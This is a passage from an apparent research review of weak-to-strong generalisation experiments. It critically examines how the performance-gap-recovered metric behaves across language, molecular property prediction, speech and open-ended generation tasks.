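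For language tasks, Burns and colleagues defined an item's difficulty as the smallest model size at and above which every model answered it correctly. When every run used the same number of correct labels, training on harder items generally gave higher accuracy on the full test set, although large models trained on easy items often performed well too. They also had GPT-4 rank questions by difficulty and trained models on the easiest 30% or 50%. These models generalised to harder questions better than those in the main weak-to-strong experiments, possibly because noisy rankings let some hard questions into the "easy" set.

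These experiments show a weakness of averaging over a test set. A student could have a high PGR because it improved greatly on easy and medium puzzles, even if training added nothing on the hardest ones. In the safety problem, the hardest questions matter most, since people can already check the easy ones. Reporting a separate PGR for each difficulty level would help, as long as experimenters also report the untrained model's score at each level.

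### Predicting the properties of molecules

The strong model in the molecular experiments is MolBERT, which has the same architecture as the language model BERT but was trained on molecules written as strings of characters instead of ordinary text. Its pretraining consisted of 100 passes through GuacaMol, a large collection of molecules.

Charikar and colleagues used MolBERT to test their misfit theorem, under which the student should improve on its supervisor by at least the average squared disagreement between them. Their three datasets cover physical properties: ESOL (solubility in water), FreeSolv (the energy change when a molecule dissolves in water) and Lipop (how readily a molecule dissolves in fats compared with water). The supervisors were eight transformers that had two layers each, compared with MolBERT's twelve, and were pretrained for only two passes over the data. For every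 model, the researchers froze the representations, trained a linear layer on top and measured squared error.

Plots show the gain rising with the misfit, and Charikar and colleagues conclude that the misfit predicts the gain accurately. Their tables are less favourable to that conclusion. For each supervisor, the tables list the student's error and the theorem's upper limit on it, which is the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The table below summarises these results, averaged over three splits of each dataset. The last two rows are calculated from the published averages.

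| | Lipop | ESOL | FreeSolv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's error | 1.07 to 1.24 | 1.39 to 3.44 | 3.84 to 10.45 |
| Amount by which it exceeds the limit | 0.04 to 0.17 | 1.14 to 3.43 | 0.09 to 6.53 |
| Rank correlation between limit and error | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

The student's error is above the limit in all 24 cases, so the gain is always smaller than the misfit. The simple limit applies only if the student can represent the right answer perfectly and has unlimited weak labels, so these results don't contradict the mathematics. The excess is small on Lipop, but on the other two datasets it is often about as large as the student's error, which makes the limit almost useless for predicting how well a particular student will do.

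The limit is better at ranking supervisors. Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the student for which it is lowest. This rule picks the best of the eight students on Lipop and ESOL, but on FreeSolv it picks one with an error of 5.00 when the best has 3.84. Calculating the limit also requires correct labels to measure the supervisor's true error, and anyone with those labels could measure each student's error directly.

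Charikar and colleagues report no ceiling for these datasets, so the results can't be converted into PGRs. Training a linear layer on MolBERT's features with correct labels would provide one. This would take little compute, since all the MolBERT experiments together finished within six hours on two small graphics processors. It would also indicate how far MolBERT is from being able to represent the right answer, and so how much of the excess over the limit comes from assuming that it can.

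Xue and colleagues used the same three datasets and the same strong model to test their label-free measure of overlap between representations. Their 150 supervisors came in three sizes and had 1 to 50 passes of pretraining. The measure tracked the student's error even when the supervisor's size alone could not explain it. For example, one supervisor's student did better than the student of a supervisor twice as large, probably because the smaller supervisor had more pretraining.

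The molecular experiment is in one respect a stricter test than their experiment with large language models, because they used the same settings for the measure on all three molecular datasets. For the language models, they tuned the settings separately for each dataset and reported the best correlation. But the molecular experiment compares the measure only with the student's error, not with PGR.

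The two studies are not independent, since they share a strong model, its pretraining data and all three datasets. MolBERT may also be affected by pretraining leakage. The title of the paper that introduced it mentions "domain-relevant auxiliary tasks", and if these included predicting chemical properties, the model had already been trained on something close to the test. Still, the molecular results match those on text fairly well. Charikar and colleagues saw much the same relation between gain and misfit when BERT models scored pupils' essays and when French language models rated reviews of public services. So there is some evidence that the theory of weak-to-strong gains applies to molecules, but no evidence about whether PGR means the same thing for molecules as it does for text.

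### PGR when the score is an error

For a task scored by error, where lower is better, the formula becomes

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{E_w - E_s}{E_w - E_c}$$

where $E_w$, $E_s$ and $E_c$ are the errors of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model. This is the original formula with the signs reversed above and below the line, so 0 and 1 keep their meanings. Changing the unit of measurement makes no difference either, because it multiplies all the differences by the same factor. The choice of error measure, however, can change PGR a great deal.

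In a theoretical example from Xue and colleagues, the supervisor's main feature is a mixture of the right answer and random noise, with 60% of its variance coming from the answer. The student's main feature is the right answer itself. Because the supervisor's feature is noisy, its predictions stay closer to the average than the right answers do. The student learns from many of these predictions, so the noise averages out, but the pull toward the average remains. As a result, the student predicts only about 60% of each answer's true distance from the average.

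Xue and colleagues calculate squared errors of about 0.40 for the supervisor, 0.16 for the student and near zero for the ceiling. The other rows follow from the same set-up.

| Measure | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 | 60% |
| Root mean squared error | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0 | 37% |
| Correlation with the right answer | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

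Every row uses the same three models. The student puts the molecules in the right order, so it would be perfect for a chemist who only wants to know which dissolve best, but not for one who needs the actual solubility. Taking the square root of the errors always lowers PGR if the student's error lies between the other two, and work on molecules commonly reports errors both with and without the square root. A regression PGR therefore means little unless the experimenters name the measure.

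Squared error also has no upper limit, so a very bad supervisor can make almost any student look good. If the supervisor's error is 100, the student's 10 and the ceiling model's 1, PGR is 91%, even though the student's error is ten times the ceiling model's. This is less of a problem on a yes-or-no task, because a supervisor rarely does much worse than guessing. In regression, the equivalent of guessing is always predicting the average. A supervisor that does worse than this is too poor for PGR to be informative.

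### Speech, time series and proteins

Speech recognition researchers often train one model on another's transcripts, which seems to suit weak-to-strong experiments, but the labels usually come from a model at least as good as the student. In *Conformer-1* (2024), a strong model, itself trained on human transcripts, labelled more recordings to bring the training data up to 570,000 hours. In *Self-Taught Recognizer* (2024), a speech model transcribes recordings from an unfamiliar setting and then trains on the best of its own transcripts, so there is no gap in ability between supervisor and student.

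*Better Pseudo-labeling with Multi-ASR Fusion and Error Correction by SpeechLLM* (2025) comes closer because it includes the run a ceiling requires, in which a speech recogniser is trained on ground truth transcripts. The researchers also trained the same kind of recogniser on several sets of transcripts from a group of existing recognisers, with a language model correcting the output in some versions. The design doesn't ensure that this group is weaker than the student. One recogniser in the group had already been trained on LibriSpeech, one of the study's two datasets, so some of its transcripts may have been memorised ground truth.

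A true weak-to-strong version would need only a small speech recogniser to supervise a large one. The score would be the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

Four arXiv searches, two on speech and audio and one each on time series and proteins, found no experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Four searches are too few to establish that none exist. They did not cover graphs, robotics, reinforcement learning, image generation, or medical data other than images, so the lack of examples from those fields is not evidence either way. The tumour slides in Jeon and colleagues' study are one medical case with a ceiling trained on ground truth, but both networks were general image models.

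### Tasks without a single correct output

Chess puzzles have one best answer, even though the model has to write it out. Other tasks, such as summarizing an article, making a picture that fits a description or having a robot clear a table, can be done well in many ways. Measuring a ceiling for such a task requires good outputs for the strong model to learn from and a way to score whatever the model produces, and both involve choices that a yes-or-no task doesn't require.

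In some tasks, experimenters can check the final result even when the path to it varies. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), the supervisor writes worked solutions to problems. The researchers compared training the student on all of these solutions, on those their method selected, and on only those with a correct final answer. Selecting by correct answer uses ground truth, so it is not a permissible method, but it shows what a perfect filter for final answers could achieve with the supervisor's solutions.

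| Supervisor | All solutions | Selected solutions | Only correct answers | Share of the filter's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 42.38% | 53.68% | 54.21% | 96% |
| Gemma-2B | 29.04% | 42.91% | 46.40% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.33% | 65.96% | 67.55% | 74% |

The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, shows how much of the benefit of removing wrong answers the researchers obtained without knowing which answers were wrong. This is a narrower measure than PGR, and it starts from the naive student instead of the supervisor. A ceiling of this kind requires correct final answers but no correct worked solutions, so it doesn't account for solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

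Another option is to give partial credit. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) applied PGR to slot filling, where a model picks out details such as a time or a place from a request. The score combines word overlap with character overlap. If the correct entry is "seven thirty in the evening" and the model writes "seven thirty", exact matching gives no credit, while the standard word-overlap score (F1) is 0.57. Partial credit can raise or lower PGR, depending on whether the supervisor or the student makes more near misses.

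The same study calculated a PGR for each of several supervisors and averaged the results, whereas Jeon and colleagues averaged the supervisors' scores first and then calculated a single PGR. Suppose two supervisors score 40% and 70%, their student scores 80% and the ceiling model scores 90%. The first method gives a PGR of 65% and the second gives 71%.

Partial credit still assumes that a good answer resembles the reference answer, which need not be true of a summary or a picture. Experimenters could instead ask people, or a trusted model, to compare pairs of outputs, and score each model by how often its output beats a fixed opponent's. The ceiling model could then train on experts' outputs or on their preferences. These two ceilings would differ, because a model trained on experts' outputs learns to imitate them, while one trained on their preferences can produce work they prefer to their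 own. Similarly, a chess model trained on good players' moves learns to play like them rather than to find the best move.

For control tasks, such as steering a robot, the natural ceiling is the performance of the strong model trained on the true reward, the simulation's measure of success. The weak-to-strong run would instead train the strong model on the weak supervisor's judgement. This ceiling depends heavily on training time, because an agent that learns by trial and error may keep improving as long as it trains.

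The best-known method for raising PGR, the confidence loss, would also need changes because it requires a fixed set of answers. Burns and colleagues also tried a version that multiplies the two models' probabilities to form the target. It beat naive training on two language tasks but did worse than the main confidence loss. They suggest it could be adapted for generation because it does not depend on balancing the answers within each batch.
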